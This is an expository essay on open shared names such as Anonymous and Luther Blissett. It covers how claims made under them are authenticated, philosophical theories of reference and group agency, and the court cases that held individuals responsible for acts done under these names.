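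An Anon who wanted to disown him could truthfully say that none of the main networks had been involved, but any stronger disavowal had to appeal to values. The obvious argument is that Anonymous stands for privacy and this man violated the privacy of women in a vulnerable position. An Anon who applied that argument consistently would also have to disown the hackers who took part in an Anonymous protest against San Francisco's transit agency in August 2011 and, as Coleman reports, released its customers' data to attract press attention.

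The hack was clearly out of character for Anonymous. That doesn't make it illegitimate, because earnest street protest was out of character too until the campaign against Scientology.

In the talk *How Anonymous (Narrowly) Evaded the Cyberterrorism Rhetorical Machine*, Coleman argues that a name with no single creed is hard to condemn as a single thing, which helps explain why officials failed to make the public see Anonymous as terrorists. But without a creed, people who use the name have no text to quote against another user they are ashamed of.

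### What adopters use in place of a gatekeeper

No one can rule on who is genuine, so adopters and their audiences have found other ways to decide which claims to believe. The most useful is probably to check where a claim appears. Coleman notes that people could usually link an operation to a particular chat network or to a Twitter account set up for it, such as @OpLastResort. This gives the people who run well-known channels some power as gatekeepers, and newcomers are less likely to be believed even though they have the same right to the name. Channels are not fully reliable, however, because people on these networks sometimes denied their own operations.

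A consistent style helps readers recognise a persona but proves almost nothing about a particular statement. Anyone can copy the mask and the slogans, as the file on Sony's server showed. The more readers rely on style, the more they trust good mimics and suspect honest adopters who write differently. Relying on style also makes the persona harder to change, which matters for a name that moved from pizza deliveries to politics.

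Some adopters announce an act beforehand. In January 2012 people writing as Anonymous named Polish government websites as prime targets in a protest against a copyright treaty, and the sites then went down. Someone who only heard about the outage afterward could not have written that announcement. But advance notice warns the target and the police, so it doesn't suit an operation that depends on surprise. It also shows only that the writers expected the attack, not that they carried it out.

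Proof of access is stronger, because strangers can check it. The hackers who broke into the security firm HBGary in 2011 took over its chief executive's Twitter account, which left little doubt about the breach. Anonymous Sudan posted links that let followers check whether a website was down. When a self-described Anonymous cell claimed in August 2012 to have hacked the PlayStation Network again, it released log-in details as evidence. SiliconANGLE (2012) reports that Sony called the claim fraudulent, and that other users had already begun to recognise the details as part of the previous year's leak.

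This kind of proof has limits too. Coleman found that an Anonymous group might take credit for a hack that another hacker had handed to it, so having the data doesn't always mean the group stole it. Claims made without evidence can also take a lot of time to check. When someone using the Anonymous name claimed to have hacked the American electrical grid, Monsegur had to ask around before the government learned that the claim was a hoax. And demanding proof of access favours people with technical skills, because someone who organises a march or writes a manifesto has no stolen password to show.

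Finally, adopters can refuse to publicise an act they dislike, which is the closest they can come to expelling someone. The people behind large Anonymous accounts used to coordinate "Twitter storms", all posting about an issue under the same hashtag, and they could withhold that help from an operation by staying quiet. Refusing publicity leaves the name open but gives people with many followers more say over what the public associates with it. It also fails when newspapers are interested anyway, as they were bound to be in an attack on an abortion provider.

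### Trademarks and keys

A trademark would give its owner some control over who uses the name, at least on merchandise. In 2012 a French company, Early Flicker, registered the Anonymous emblem of a headless man in a suit, along with a slogan, as trademarks in France. People acting as Anonymous responded with threats. The company might have been able to stop rival T-shirt sellers, but not a hacker signing a manifesto, because trademark law governs the use of a name in trade. An adopter who registered the name to protect it would have to give a legal name and then choose whom to sue, which would defeat much of the purpose of sharing the name.

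Warner Bros. holds rights in the version of the Guy Fawkes mask from the film *V for Vendetta* and has earned money from official copies. This has not given the studio any say over who wears the mask to protest, and the Polish politicians who wanted masks in parliament used paper ones instead.

Cryptography can settle authenticity without a court, but only for a name that somebody controls. In 2008, an unknown person or group published the design of the digital currency Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Anyone can use the name, but a claim to be the original Satoshi can be tested, because Satoshi used *digital signatures*. These depend on a pair of very long numbers called keys. The holder signs a message with the private key, which is kept secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message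 since. Some of the public keys in Bitcoin's earliest records almost certainly belong to Satoshi, so a claimant could provide strong evidence by signing a new message with one of the matching private keys.

The message has to be new because anyone can copy an old signature. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who announced in 2016 that he was Satoshi, published a supposed proof that reused a 2009 signature already in Bitcoin's public records. This was much like passing off the old PlayStation data as a new hack. In 2024 the High Court in London ruled that Wright was not Satoshi.

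Even a valid new signature shows only that someone with the key approved the message, and that person might have stolen or inherited the key. A missing signature doesn't prove that a claimant is lying, since people lose keys. A key also would not have helped against Sabu, who could have signed every message himself while FBI agents watched.

Adopters of an open name can't get the same benefit by sharing one key. If they publish the private key, anyone can sign and the signature proves nothing. If only a few people hold it, they become gatekeepers and the name becomes a collective pseudonym. A workable compromise is for each group to sign with its own key while still using the common name. AnonOps could then have signed its denial of the Sony breach. Readers would have known that the denial came from the same people as earlier AnonOps statements, and anyone else could still have spoken as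 Anonymous.

The adopters would bear most of the risk of this arrangement. Signatures link each statement to every other statement signed with the same key, so police who found the key on someone's laptop could connect that person to years of activity. A Luddite who sealed every threatening letter with the same ring would have taken a similar risk.

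## Does an open name refer to anyone, and can it be an agent?

When somebody signs a leaflet "Luther Blissett", the signature usually refers to whoever wrote it. It is much harder to find one thing that every use of the name refers to, and the main theories of names give answers ranging from a retired footballer to nobody. All the people who use an open name do not together make up a single agent either, because they have no way to settle what they jointly believe or intend. Smaller groups among them can settle this, and such groups did much of what newspapers credited to Anonymous.

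### Kripke's chains

Modern discussion of names mostly starts from *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures that the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave in 1970. *The Links of Causal Chains* (Kamp, 2022) summarises the central idea as follows. Someone introduces a name as a label for a thing, in a kind of baptism, then passes it on to other people, who pass it on in turn. Suppose two parents name their baby Alice. Thirty years later, a stranger overhears someone grumbling about Alice and asks what she did. The question is about that baby, now grown up, even if everything the stranger has heard about her is false, because the stranger's use of the name leads back through other speakers to the parents. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) notes that Kripke regarded this as more of a "picture" than a theory.

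Kripke was arguing against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions people associate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* quotes a version by the British philosopher Peter Strawson, in which a group of speakers are asked to write down the main facts about Socrates and their most common answers are combined. "Socrates" then refers to the one person of whom a reasonable share of those answers is true. Kripke replied that the most common answers may all be wrong. Many people would once have described Columbus as the first European to visit the Americas. He wasn't, but they were still talking about Columbus.

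Neither view works well for Ned Ludd. If the name came from a man who destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779, Kripke's chain seems to lead back to him. But the spies who hunted for General Ludd in 1812 were not looking for an ageing frame-breaker from Leicester. Strawson's method picks out no one, because nobody commanded the army that the magistrates and their informers described.

On a related difficulty, Strawson wrote that if half the facts about Socrates were true of one man and half of another, there would be no straightforward answer to whether a statement about Socrates was true. A similar set of facts about Luther Blissett would include five goals for AC Milan, a radio show in Bologna and a long novel about the Reformation, which were the work of different people.

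### A bearer who isn't finished

Deseriis accepts that baptism and transmission explain ordinary names. Kripke called such names *rigid designators* because they keep the same bearer when we talk about how things might have gone, so "If Socrates had become a sailor" is still about Socrates. Deseriis argues that open names work differently, because their use by many people shows that a name can designate a subject that is "not fully individuated". In *I am the Donald* (2017), Deseriis describes open names as "denoting without identifying", and adds that fixed names are especially useful to modern states, which need to keep track of people whose other properties change.

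The phrase "not fully individuated" comes from the work of Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who thought that an individual is never finished. He saw a person as the current result of individuation, a process that continues throughout life and takes place partly between people. Simondon called this shared part *transindividual*. On this view, Luther Blissett is a subject still being formed, and people who adopt the name change themselves a little as they change him.

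The Italian activists called such a subject a *condividuo*, or "condividual", from the verb *condividere*, "to share". Raunig quotes Deseriis's recollection that the condividual emerged on *Radio Blissett* as "a strange polyphonous being", with each caller adding a distinct voice. Raunig would also count the studio equipment and the sounds as part of it, which would make the bearer of the name even harder to identify.

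Deseriis is surely right that nobody baptised one person "Luther Blissett" in Bologna in 1994. But it doesn't follow that the activists named one unusual subject made up of the many people who used the name. That conclusion needs some reason to think that the name has a single bearer at all.

Kripke's account also handles unfinished things without much trouble. Parents name children before they are born, and a developer can name a town that exists only on a plan. A town can also grow, shrink and have vague edges without anyone losing track of what its name refers to. An open name is harder to explain because its inventors never settled what sort of thing they were naming. *Naming and Referring*, a philosophical study of proper names, suggests a way to keep Kripke's chain without requiring them to have settled this. In its account, the circumstances in which people introduce a name determine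 its meaning, but the name need not refer to an individual. Someone could then introduce "Luther Blissett" as the name of a part to be played, and later speakers would inherit that meaning.

### Three simpler answers

The name "Luther Blissett" may just be ambiguous. Thousands of people are called Alice, and some philosophers treat these as thousands of separate names that sound the same, each with its own baptism. On this view, the footballer's parents gave him one name and the activists deliberately made another from it, just as the people who named Paris, Texas, made a new name from the French city's. Each later adopter makes yet another by signing with it.

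This explains how people talk about adopters. The person who corresponded with the journalist Baker was "one of the world's Luther Blissetts", just as two authors might be "two famous Alices". It doesn't explain the shared reputation. A woman named Alice gets no credit for Alice Walker's novels, whereas adopters of an open name gain from what others have done under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article points out that anyone who says "Zera Yacob" has to mean either a seventeenth-century philosopher or a fifteenth-century Ethiopian emperor. But someone who reads a Blissett leaflet usually can't choose between the name's bearers in this way, and may not care to.

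A view similar to the ambiguity view compares an open name to the word "I", which by a fixed rule refers to whoever is speaking. "Luther Blissett" would refer to whoever is signing. That fits the radio show, where a caller could disagree with what "I" had said a minute earlier. It fits newspapers badly, because a reporter who writes that Luther Blissett fooled a television programme is not referring to themselves.

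Another answer is that Luther Blissett is a fictional character, like Sherlock Holmes. He has a face, a temperament and several incompatible childhoods, all invented. This explains how someone can know what Luther Blissett is like without knowing anyone who has adopted the name. But Holmes's cases are also fictional, whereas a real news agency sent out the story of the missing artist Harry Kipper, and real police stopped the night bus in Rome.

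Finally, the name could refer to a practice, in the way that "carnival" refers to something people do. This allows for any number of participants and needs no hidden person behind them. It also explains why the veterans' mock suicide in 1999 didn't end Luther Blissett, because a practice continues as long as some people keep it up. The drawback is grammatical, since people say that Luther Blissett wrote, lied and confessed, and a practice can't do any of those things.

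### Madagascar and Monty Cantsin

Names can also move from one bearer to another. The British philosopher Gareth Evans used this fact against Kripke in a 1973 paper that most discussions of names still cite (Sainsbury 2025). According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the main example is "Madagascar", which originally named a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it, and the name became attached to the island off the coast. If the first naming permanently fixed what a name refers to, people who say "Madagascar" today would be talking about the mainland.

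The change was slower than this summary suggests. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, about two hundred years after Polo's death, so Polo's mistake alone does not explain it.

Evans's remedy was to distinguish a naming practice's producers from its consumers. Producers know the bearer and can recognise it, like sailors who have landed on the island and call it Madagascar. Consumers pick up the name from others. What the name refers to depends on what its producers have been dealing with, so the referent can change when new producers deal with something else. In defence of Kripke, Santambrogio (2014) argues in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?* that the name's referent didn't change and that people had created a new name.

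The same disagreement arises over Monty Cantsin. David Zack and Maris Kundzins introduced the name for a pop-star persona that anyone could adopt, but later most outsiders who used it meant Istvan Kantor. On Evans's account, Kantor could have become the bearer of the name because enough curators and reviewers had met him and called him Cantsin, whether or not Zack agreed. On Santambrogio's account, there would be two names that sound alike, one for Kantor and one for the shared persona, and anyone could still adopt the second however famous Kantor became.

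The second description seems better here. Nobody now uses "Madagascar" for the mainland, but many people were still calling themselves Monty Cantsin when outsiders already associated the name with one man. Both uses continued, and people quarrelled because each side wanted the other's to stop. If everyone but Kantor had given up the name, it would have been a good example for Evans.

The name Luther Blissett causes a different problem for Evans. Anyone can truthfully introduce anyone else with the words "This is Luther Blissett", so the name's producers apply it to hundreds of different people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Evans thought that a name fails to refer when the identifications behind it conflict, while the American philosopher David Lewis thought that its reference becomes indeterminate.

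### Who wrote *Q*?

Four men wrote the novel *Q*, but the cover credits Luther Blissett. Whether "Luther Blissett wrote *Q*" is true depends on what the name refers to.

| If "Luther Blissett" refers to ... | ... then "Luther Blissett wrote *Q*" is |
|---|---|
| The footballer | False |
| Whoever signed the work in question | True, because the four novelists signed it and wrote it |
| Everyone who uses the name | False, because almost none of them had any part in it |
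| A fictional character | True only in the legend, as Dr Watson is the author of the Holmes stories only within those stories |
| A practice | False if taken literally, though the novel came out of the practice |
| Deseriis's partly formed subject | Presumably true, with the four novelists as part of the author |
| Nobody, because the identifications conflict | Not true, because there is nobody for it to be about |

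Even careful readers confuse these answers. Ovan (2005), in *Q's General Intellect*, attributes the novel to "the writers' collective 'Luther Blissett Project'", which credits a whole network with the work of four people. The mistake is natural, since readers who see a name on a cover expect an author. Giuntoli, who studies literary names, calls an author's name the bridge between readers and the words they read, and says that when it falls down they can only guess what is on the other side, as many readers of *Q* did when they guessed that Umberto Eco had written it.

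The novel is about the reverse situation, in which one man has many names. Ovan describes its hero as a heretic on the run who takes a new name in almost every town. Kripke's theory can easily handle this case, because the chain of uses behind each name leads back to the same man.

People probably use "Luther Blissett" in at least two ways and switch between them without noticing, as film fans do with "James Bond". "Bond drinks martinis" is about the character, but someone who says "I saw James Bond at the airport" means an actor. Similarly, "Luther Blissett is a trickster" describes a character, while "Luther Blissett wrote *Q*" is about the people who were playing him at the time. The character account therefore applies to claims about what Blissett is like, and the ambiguity account applies to claims about who did something.

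A theory that ties reference to the occasion of use makes this easier to accept. Keith Donnellan, an American philosopher who criticised the description view at about the same time as Kripke, held that what a speaker refers to depends on the historical explanation of that particular remark. The same person can therefore use the same name to refer to different things, even within one naming practice. Philosophers still disagree about whether Donnellan or Kripke was right. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, replies to Jessica Pepp, one of a group of "neo-Donnellanians" who reject Kripke's account. Open names are a reason to take Donnellan's side seriously, though a follower of Kripke can reply that a word with several uses is several names.

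### What a group agent needs

Even if an open name has no single bearer in the ordinary sense, it could still belong to a *group agent*, a group that acts as a unit, such as a company or a trade union. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the conditions for being a group agent in *Group Agency* (2011), and Pettit restates the main ones in *Five elements of group agency* (2023).

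Pettit starts with a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has a goal, represents where the bottles are, and adjusts its movements to each one's size and position. A group agent also needs goals and representations, which its members share in the sense that they act on them when acting for the group. The group has to keep these consistent enough to guide action, even when circumstances change or members leave.

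Plenty of joint action falls short of this. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain into the water. They save the child together, but they have no procedure for making other plans. Nothing about the group lets us infer what it would have done if they had all been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff.

Most of the thousands who joined AnonOps's chat channels in December 2010 were like the people on the beach. They saw an attack on PayPal under way and joined in. There is no fact about what they would have done together if PayPal had given in on the first morning. The people who ran Op Australia, the channel led by Juzzy, are a better candidate for a group agent. They had a settled way of making decisions, even without Juzzy, so someone could have predicted what they would do next.

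Members of a group agent also have to go along with its decisions knowingly, though not always gladly. Pettit's example is an employee whose only alternative is starvation. And the group needs a voice, either a spokesperson or a procedure such as voting, whose declarations its members will act on. When a company's board announces that the company intends to close a factory, the announcement creates that intention rather than reporting an existing one, provided that the staff go along with it.

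### The discursive dilemma

A group that forms its views by majority vote can commit itself to a contradiction even when every member is consistent. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three hackers, A, B and C, are considering an attack on a company's website. Let *p* be "the company is helping to censor people" and *q* be "jamming its website would do some good". They vote on *p*, on *q*, and then on "*p* and *q*".

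| | *p* | *q* | *p and q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

None of the three has made a mistake. A and C each reject one claim, so they rightly reject the combination. But the group now accepts *p*, accepts *q* and denies that both are true.

The trouble arises because two majorities can overlap very little. If 51 people out of 101 accept *p* and 51 accept *q*, as few as 51 + 51 − 101 = 1 may accept both. The other 100 can all reject the combination without contradicting themselves. With three claims, there may be nobody who accepts them all. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each doubts a different claim: that the danger is serious, that the device works, or that they can afford it. All three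 claims pass by two votes to one, but every worker opposes the purchase.

The contradiction can also build up over time. A political party might vote against raising taxes in March, for more defence spending in June and for more spending on everything else in September, even if no member held all three views. Open names are especially prone to this because the people who use the name in September may not be the ones who used it in March.

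List and Pettit proved that, under fairly modest conditions, the problem with majority voting can also arise with roughly any other rule that works out the group's view on each claim from the members' views on that claim alone. A group can require unanimity instead, but then it will often be unable to decide anything.

Pettit recommends a straw vote, in which the members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If there is a conflict, they find the smallest set of votes that can't all stand and give up at least one. A, B and C could abandon *p*, abandon *q* or accept the combination after all. In each case the group ends up with a view that most of its members voted against, which is why Pettit says that such a group has a mind of its own. If nobody will give way, the group may have to dissolve.

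Now suppose that A, B and C are acting as Anonymous, and they decide to drop *q* and call off the attack. D, who has never heard of them, accepts both claims and attacks the website as Anonymous. D never joined their group, so D isn't defying its decision. Including D in the next vote won't help, because E may be somewhere else with a different plan. The procedure needs a list of voters, and an open name doesn't come with one. If the three drew up a list and managed to stop everyone else from using the name, they would have the consistency they wanted, but the name would become a collective pseudonym.

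For the same reason, nobody can make promises for an open name. Pettit distinguishes between reporting an intention, avowing it and pledging it. Someone who reports an intention has two excuses for not acting on it: they were mistaken about what they intended, or they changed their mind. Someone who avows the intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who pledges it gives up both. A company can pledge because its spokesperson's words settle what it intends and it has reasons to keep its word. When people writing as Anonymous suspended their attacks on the PlayStation Network in April 2011, they could pledge only that they themselves would hold off.

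### Do the conditions ask too much?

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the axioms behind List and Pettit's proof are not natural, either as descriptions of how groups judge or as standards for how they should. If so, irreducible group agents may be rarer than List and Pettit suppose. The users of an open name would still not be a group agent, because they have no common procedure.

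The British philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit criticises, took the much less demanding view that to talk about a group's beliefs is only to talk about what all or most of its members believe. On that view, "Anonymous opposes censorship" requires no procedure, but it still requires some idea of who counts as a member. Researchers who counted Anonymous Twitter accounts got very different results depending on whether they started from profiles or from a hashtag.

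The organisation scholars Dobusch and Schoeneborn offer a looser standard in *Fluidity, Identity, and Organizationality*. They argue that groups with unclear membership can become actors to some degree through *identity claims*, which are statements about what the group is or does. People then argue over whether somebody made a given claim on the group's behalf. By this standard, the quarrels over who was really Anonymous helped make it an actor.

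Their work grew out of a particular case. Dobusch (2015), in *New Paper on "Fluidity, Identity and Organizationality"*, recalls an earlier blog post about how Anonymous had "expelled" a self-identified member by publishing the person's full name, address and other contact details. This took away the anonymity that most adopters want from the name. It was closer to a punishment than an expulsion, because the victim could still have signed as Anonymous the next day, and would have had less to lose by doing so. The standard fits what happens during such a fight, but an outsider can't use it to work out what Anonymous thinks afterward, because nobody can declare the fight finished.

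### A brand, a character or several crews

If an open name isn't the name of one agent, something else has to explain why people recognise it. Beraldo treats Anonymous as a brand, a set of signs that people can attach to very different protests. The mask and the slogans make an operation recognisable whatever its target. But an ordinary brand has an owner who has a reason to protect it, because they will suffer if the product gets worse, and the label "Anonymous" has no such owner.

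The brand account also leaves out the obligation adopters feel toward the name. People who wear a famous logo rarely argue about whether they are living up to it, but adopters of open names often do. These arguments make more sense if adopters are keeping up a character. They learn how Luther Blissett behaves from earlier pranks, and later adopters learn from theirs. This character is the imaginary person that the autonome a.f.r.i.k.a. gruppe described.

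A third possibility is that several group agents share one label. AnonOps and Project Chanology had different members, methods and views about denial-of-service attacks, and each could make decisions without the other. On this account, "Anonymous contradicted itself" may be no stranger than "the Smiths disagree" when two families are called Smith. Of the three accounts, only this one identifies anyone who could have decided anything. It does little to explain why the groups resembled each other, so it works best combined with one of the others.

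### Sounding alike while disagreeing

A character can be recognisable even when the people who play it contradict one another. Many people play Father Christmas every December, copying the red suit and the laugh from other people's versions without any central coordination. Two of them may promise the same child different presents, and the child will still recognise both as Father Christmas.

This is possible because style and consistency depend on different things. A performance has the right style if it resembles enough earlier ones, which an adopter can judge alone after seeing a few. Resemblance is a matter of degree, so a few odd performances do little damage. A set of statements is consistent only if all of them could be true together, so one statement that contradicts the rest makes the whole set inconsistent. To keep it consistent, someone has to know everything asserted under the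 name and be able to withdraw some of it.

An open name can look consistent to readers even when the people using it contradict one another. Suppose that 100 people write independently under the name about the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 95% chance of taking the usual line. About 95 of them will agree, so a reader will think that the name stands for something definite. But the chance that all 100 take the usual line is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so at least one has almost certainly contradicted the rest. Real adopters read and imitate one another, which makes full agreement more likely, but they also write about more than one question, which gives them more chances to disagree.

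How much the contradictions matter depends on the character. On *Radio Blissett* they were part of the joke. They did more harm after the PlayStation breach, because Sony's customers needed to know which of the conflicting denials to believe, and all of them sounded like Anonymous.

### Which account fits which name

Luther Blissett comes closest to a character that people sustain by imitation. The Project's veterans were at most a loose group agent, with a newsletter and a style but no means of overruling anyone. The four people who wrote *Q* were a much tighter group agent. They had to agree on a plot, and they later took a name whose use they could control.

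Anonymous was more of a character while most of its activity ran through a few chat networks. As the name spread beyond them, Beraldo's description of it as a brand became more accurate. Throughout, small group agents such as Op Australia and Antisec used the name, as did crowds that joined a single action and then left. If the American prosecutors are right, Anonymous Sudan was a business that two brothers ran under the well-known name.

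Monty Cantsin started as a character and became, for most outsiders, one man's stage name.

Ned Ludd was a character in writing whose name several local crews used. If Captain Raynes was right that the boldest man in each district took the title of General Ludd, each crew may have had a spokesperson whose word its members would follow. An employer in Nottingham could therefore try to buy peace by paying the local knitters more. But no General Ludd in Nottingham could promise that the croppers in Huddersfield would leave the shearing frames alone.

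## Who has been held responsible for acts done under an open name?

Courts have punished people they could connect to a particular act, usually through a signature, an internet address or an informer's chat logs. They could not punish Luther Blissett or Anonymous, because neither shared name belongs to a person or company that anyone could sue. The people who left a trace had not always done the most, and some victims never found anyone to hold responsible.

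### The prosecutor and the book

Lucia Musti, a deputy prosecutor in Bologna, led the case against the Children of Satan, the group that members of the Luther Blissett Project had defended with hoaxes. In October 1997, after a court had acquitted the defendants, Castelvecchi published *Lasciate che i bimbi* ("Let the children"), a book signed Luther Blissett. It argued that a panic about paedophilia had become an excuse for witch-hunts, and its first chapter was about Musti's case. According to a local newspaper report translated in Wu Ming Foundation's *Child Abuse, Frame-Ups and Free Speech* (2002), the book called her "intolerant and mentally unstable" and "the armed wing of the Holy Inquisition".

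In February 1998 Musti sued Castelvecchi and two internet companies that hosted the text, because she couldn't sue Luther Blissett. She wanted 450 million lire (about €232,000), the destruction of all copies and the removal of the free electronic editions.

*Luther Blissett under the Cosh of Law*, a post by hydrarchist (2001), reprints a statement from the Project with extracts from Musti's summons. Her lawyers gave the court several grounds for making the internet companies pay. It could treat them as publishers, who share an author's liability under Italian press law, rather than as booksellers, who don't. Otherwise it could apply a rule about dangerous activities, or one about damage caused by things in a person's keeping. The lawyers argued that the companies knew what the text said about Musti and could easily have removed it.

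She also asked for the publisher's accounts and contracts, officially to find out how many copies were in circulation. The Project suspected that she really wanted the authors' names. Castelvecchi produced the contract, which Roberto Bui had signed for the collective, and told the court that Bui was the author. Bui replied that several people had written the book and that he had only signed the contract. He was now a defendant too, but complained that his opponent was his former publisher, not Musti.

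The court found for Musti but cut the damages to 80 million lire, or about €41,000. It ordered Castelvecchi to withdraw the book and destroy the remaining copies, but allowed the publisher to reissue it without the two offending passages. Castelvecchi owed about €15,500 of the damages, and Bui had to reimburse the publisher for half of that, about €7,750, which was less than a fifth of the total.

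By Bui's account, the court treated him as an accessory to what Castelvecchi had done. It did not find that he had written the book. The court's approach is defensible, since someone who arranges to publish an attack on a named person bears some responsibility for it. But a co-author who had written the worst insults and had no part in the contract owed nothing. Bui said the debt fell on "the collective I represent", so the others may have meant to help him pay, but the judgment didn't oblige them to.

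Bui may never have paid. His debt depended on the publisher paying first, and Castelvecchi's firm had gone bankrupt by January 2002, which left Musti in a queue of creditors.

Accounts of the case date the judgment to June or December 2001. Italian civil courts can take months to file their reasons, so the most likely explanation is that the judges decided on 14 June and the written judgment became public shortly before newspapers reported it on 11 December. In January 2002 Bui said that he would appeal and that he was asking political groups and squats to hold benefit parties to pay for it. It is unclear whether he filed the appeal.

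### What the judgment could not reach

Musti's summons compared the book's anti-copyright notice to a "license to kill", because it let anyone spread the alleged libel. The comparison was melodramatic but had some basis, since a publisher can usually stop printing a book and recall the unsold copies, whereas here strangers already had permission to copy it. Musti's lawsuit probably brought the book more readers. In March 1998 the Project asked people with websites to put up copies in solidarity, and Hydrarchist's post lists thirteen addresses where the Italian text was still available after the judgment, including one in Japan and the Children of Satan's own site.

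Musti had been wrong about the main issue. In January 2000 an appeal court confirmed the acquittals of Marco Dimitri, the group's leader, and the other defendants, three of whom had spent a year in jail. In *Satanism*, Blissett (2000) called the verdict "Blissett's Austerlitz, Musti's Waterloo", but Musti's civil suit was still pending, and she later won it.

The two verdicts are compatible, since a writer can be right that a prosecution was baseless and still defame the prosecutor. Bui said that Musti could not dispute the facts and so had objected to the "incivil" language. Bui was not a neutral witness, but the insults reported in the press fit this description. However, one of the two passages covered by the order was the whole chapter about the trial, so a publisher who obeyed would have had to remove the book's best evidence as well as the insults.

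### Four Luther Blissetts in the dock

On 13 March 1997, four passengers from a night bus in Rome went on trial for resisting arrest and insulting a public official. All four had given the police the name Luther Blissett, according to *LUTHER BLISSETT STILL FINDS ITALY A TRIAL* (Tandy, 1997), a *Guardian* report that calls the vehicle a tram. The shared name didn't keep the police from finding them, because they were there when the police stopped the bus.

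An unsourced 2007 version of Wikipedia's *Luther Blissett (nom de plume)* calls this a distortion. It says that eighteen people were arrested and that some of them called themselves Luther Blissett, but that nobody did so at the police station. Both accounts could be partly right if the passengers used the name in the street and gave their legal names later. That would have been sensible, because a shared name does little to protect someone the police have already detained.

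Accounts also differ on the date of the party. Some give 18 March 1995, but the defendants' lawyer gave 17 June, which matches the participants' story and is probably right. It is less clear why these four people stood trial when the police had detained more. The court adjourned until December, and the outcome is unknown.

Neither charge required the prosecutor to show who Luther Blissett was. Newspapers described the case as a trial of Luther Blissett, but the charges were about individual conduct, such as whether a defendant had pushed an officer, and using the name had no bearing on his guilt.

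### The PayPal 14

To find the people who attacked PayPal as Anonymous in December 2010, American investigators started with the company's computer records. PayPal gave the FBI a list of about 1,000 internet addresses that had sent the most traffic during the attacks. In July 2011 agents arrested fourteen people around the United States, who became known as the PayPal 14. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy and intentionally damaging a protected computer, which together carried up to fifteen years in prison.

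An internet address usually leads to whoever pays for the connection. Tracing addresses worked well against volunteers who had run Low Orbit Ion Cannon at home, but badly against the few people with botnets, because the botnet addresses would have led the police to owners who didn't know their machines had taken part. The list ranked participants by how much traffic came from their connections, which is weak evidence of who had planned the attack or recruited the others.

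Thirteen of the fourteen defendants pleaded guilty in December 2013, and the other faced a separate case in Virginia. The plea deal let most of them have the felony charge dropped if they stayed out of trouble for a year. They also agreed to pay PayPal about $5,600 each. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, which then owned PayPal, had publicly asked for leniency. He thought it unjust to hold fourteen people accountable for what perhaps a thousand had done, and argued that each should answer only for the damage they had personally caused.

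Omidyar's standard would have meant very light penalties for the defendants. If a volunteer's computer made no noticeable difference to whether PayPal's site stayed up, that person caused almost no damage. The prosecutors avoided this difficulty by charging the defendants with conspiracy, which makes a person responsible for joining a plan as well as for their own contribution to it.

### AnonOps in a London court

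British police got closer to the organisers by studying the chat channels where participants planned the attacks and looking for the same nicknames elsewhere online, where people had been less careful. The nickname Nerdo led them to Christopher Weatherhead, a student in Northampton who helped run AnonOps's chat network.

Weatherhead said he had run the network but not taken part in the attacks. In December 2012 a London jury convicted him of conspiring to impair the operation of computers, and the following month a judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. Three others had pleaded guilty. Ashley Rhodes received seven months and Peter Gibson a suspended sentence of six months, while Jake Birchall, who had been sixteen at the time, later received a community sentence. The court heard that the attacks had cost PayPal £3.5 million.

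The British sentences match people's roles better than the American charges do, since the person with the most say in the chat rooms received the longest prison sentence. But a high rank on a chat server is also only a trace, since ranked users could not always get others to follow them. The jury also had evidence of what Weatherhead had done.

### Jeremy Hammond

Jeremy Hammond hid his internet address and used several nicknames, but the FBI caught him through Sabu, an Antisec hacker he trusted who had become an informant. Sabu saved their conversations, in which Hammond mentioned earlier arrests, time in federal prison and a habit of eating food that shops had thrown away. Agents compared these details with police records, then watched his home in Chicago and checked whether his nickname went online and offline as he came and went.

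The FBI arrested Jeremy Hammond in March 2012. The next year he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy for hacking the intelligence firm Stratfor, and admitted to other hacks. The FBI counted about 60,000 credit cards stolen from Stratfor and at least $700,000 in unauthorised charges. In November 2013 Judge Loretta Preska sentenced him to ten years, the most the plea allowed. Members of LulzSec convicted in Britain that year got at most 32 months, for attacks on different targets.

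Hammond didn't deny his part, but he told the court that he had never heard of Stratfor until Sabu told him about it, after another hacker had already found a way in. The hackers also copied stolen data to a server that the FBI controlled. It would be hard to divide the blame for the Stratfor hack fairly among Hammond, the hacker who broke in first, the informant and the agents watching them, and the courts mostly didn't try. In 2014 Preska released Sabu, who had already served seven months, because he had been so helpful in catching the others.

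The police caught some important participants, not just the people who were easiest to find. Hammond was one of the most active hackers in Antisec, and Weatherhead mattered to AnonOps. But how easily the police could trace people didn't always match how responsible they were, and the mismatch was clearest in the PayPal case. Careless people leave more traces than careful ones, who tend to be more experienced. An open name probably makes the mismatch worse, because it deprives investigators of their easiest starting point, a list of members and leaders.

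### The wrong man in Ferguson

Companies that Anonymous attacked had server records, lawyers and the FBI's attention, but a private person accused by someone using an open name may have none of these. On 9 August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed black teenager. The police at first refused to name the officer, so people acting as Anonymous tried to identify him. They argued in a chat room about whether their evidence was good enough, and some urged the others to wait. On 14 August a Twitter account called TheAnonMessage published a name and photographs anyway.

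The man it named was a police dispatcher in St. Ann, a nearby town. He had never worked for the Ferguson police and had nothing to do with the shooting. The county police publicly said the name was wrong, and Twitter suspended the account, but the man had already received death threats. The Ferguson police named the officer, Darren Wilson, the next day.

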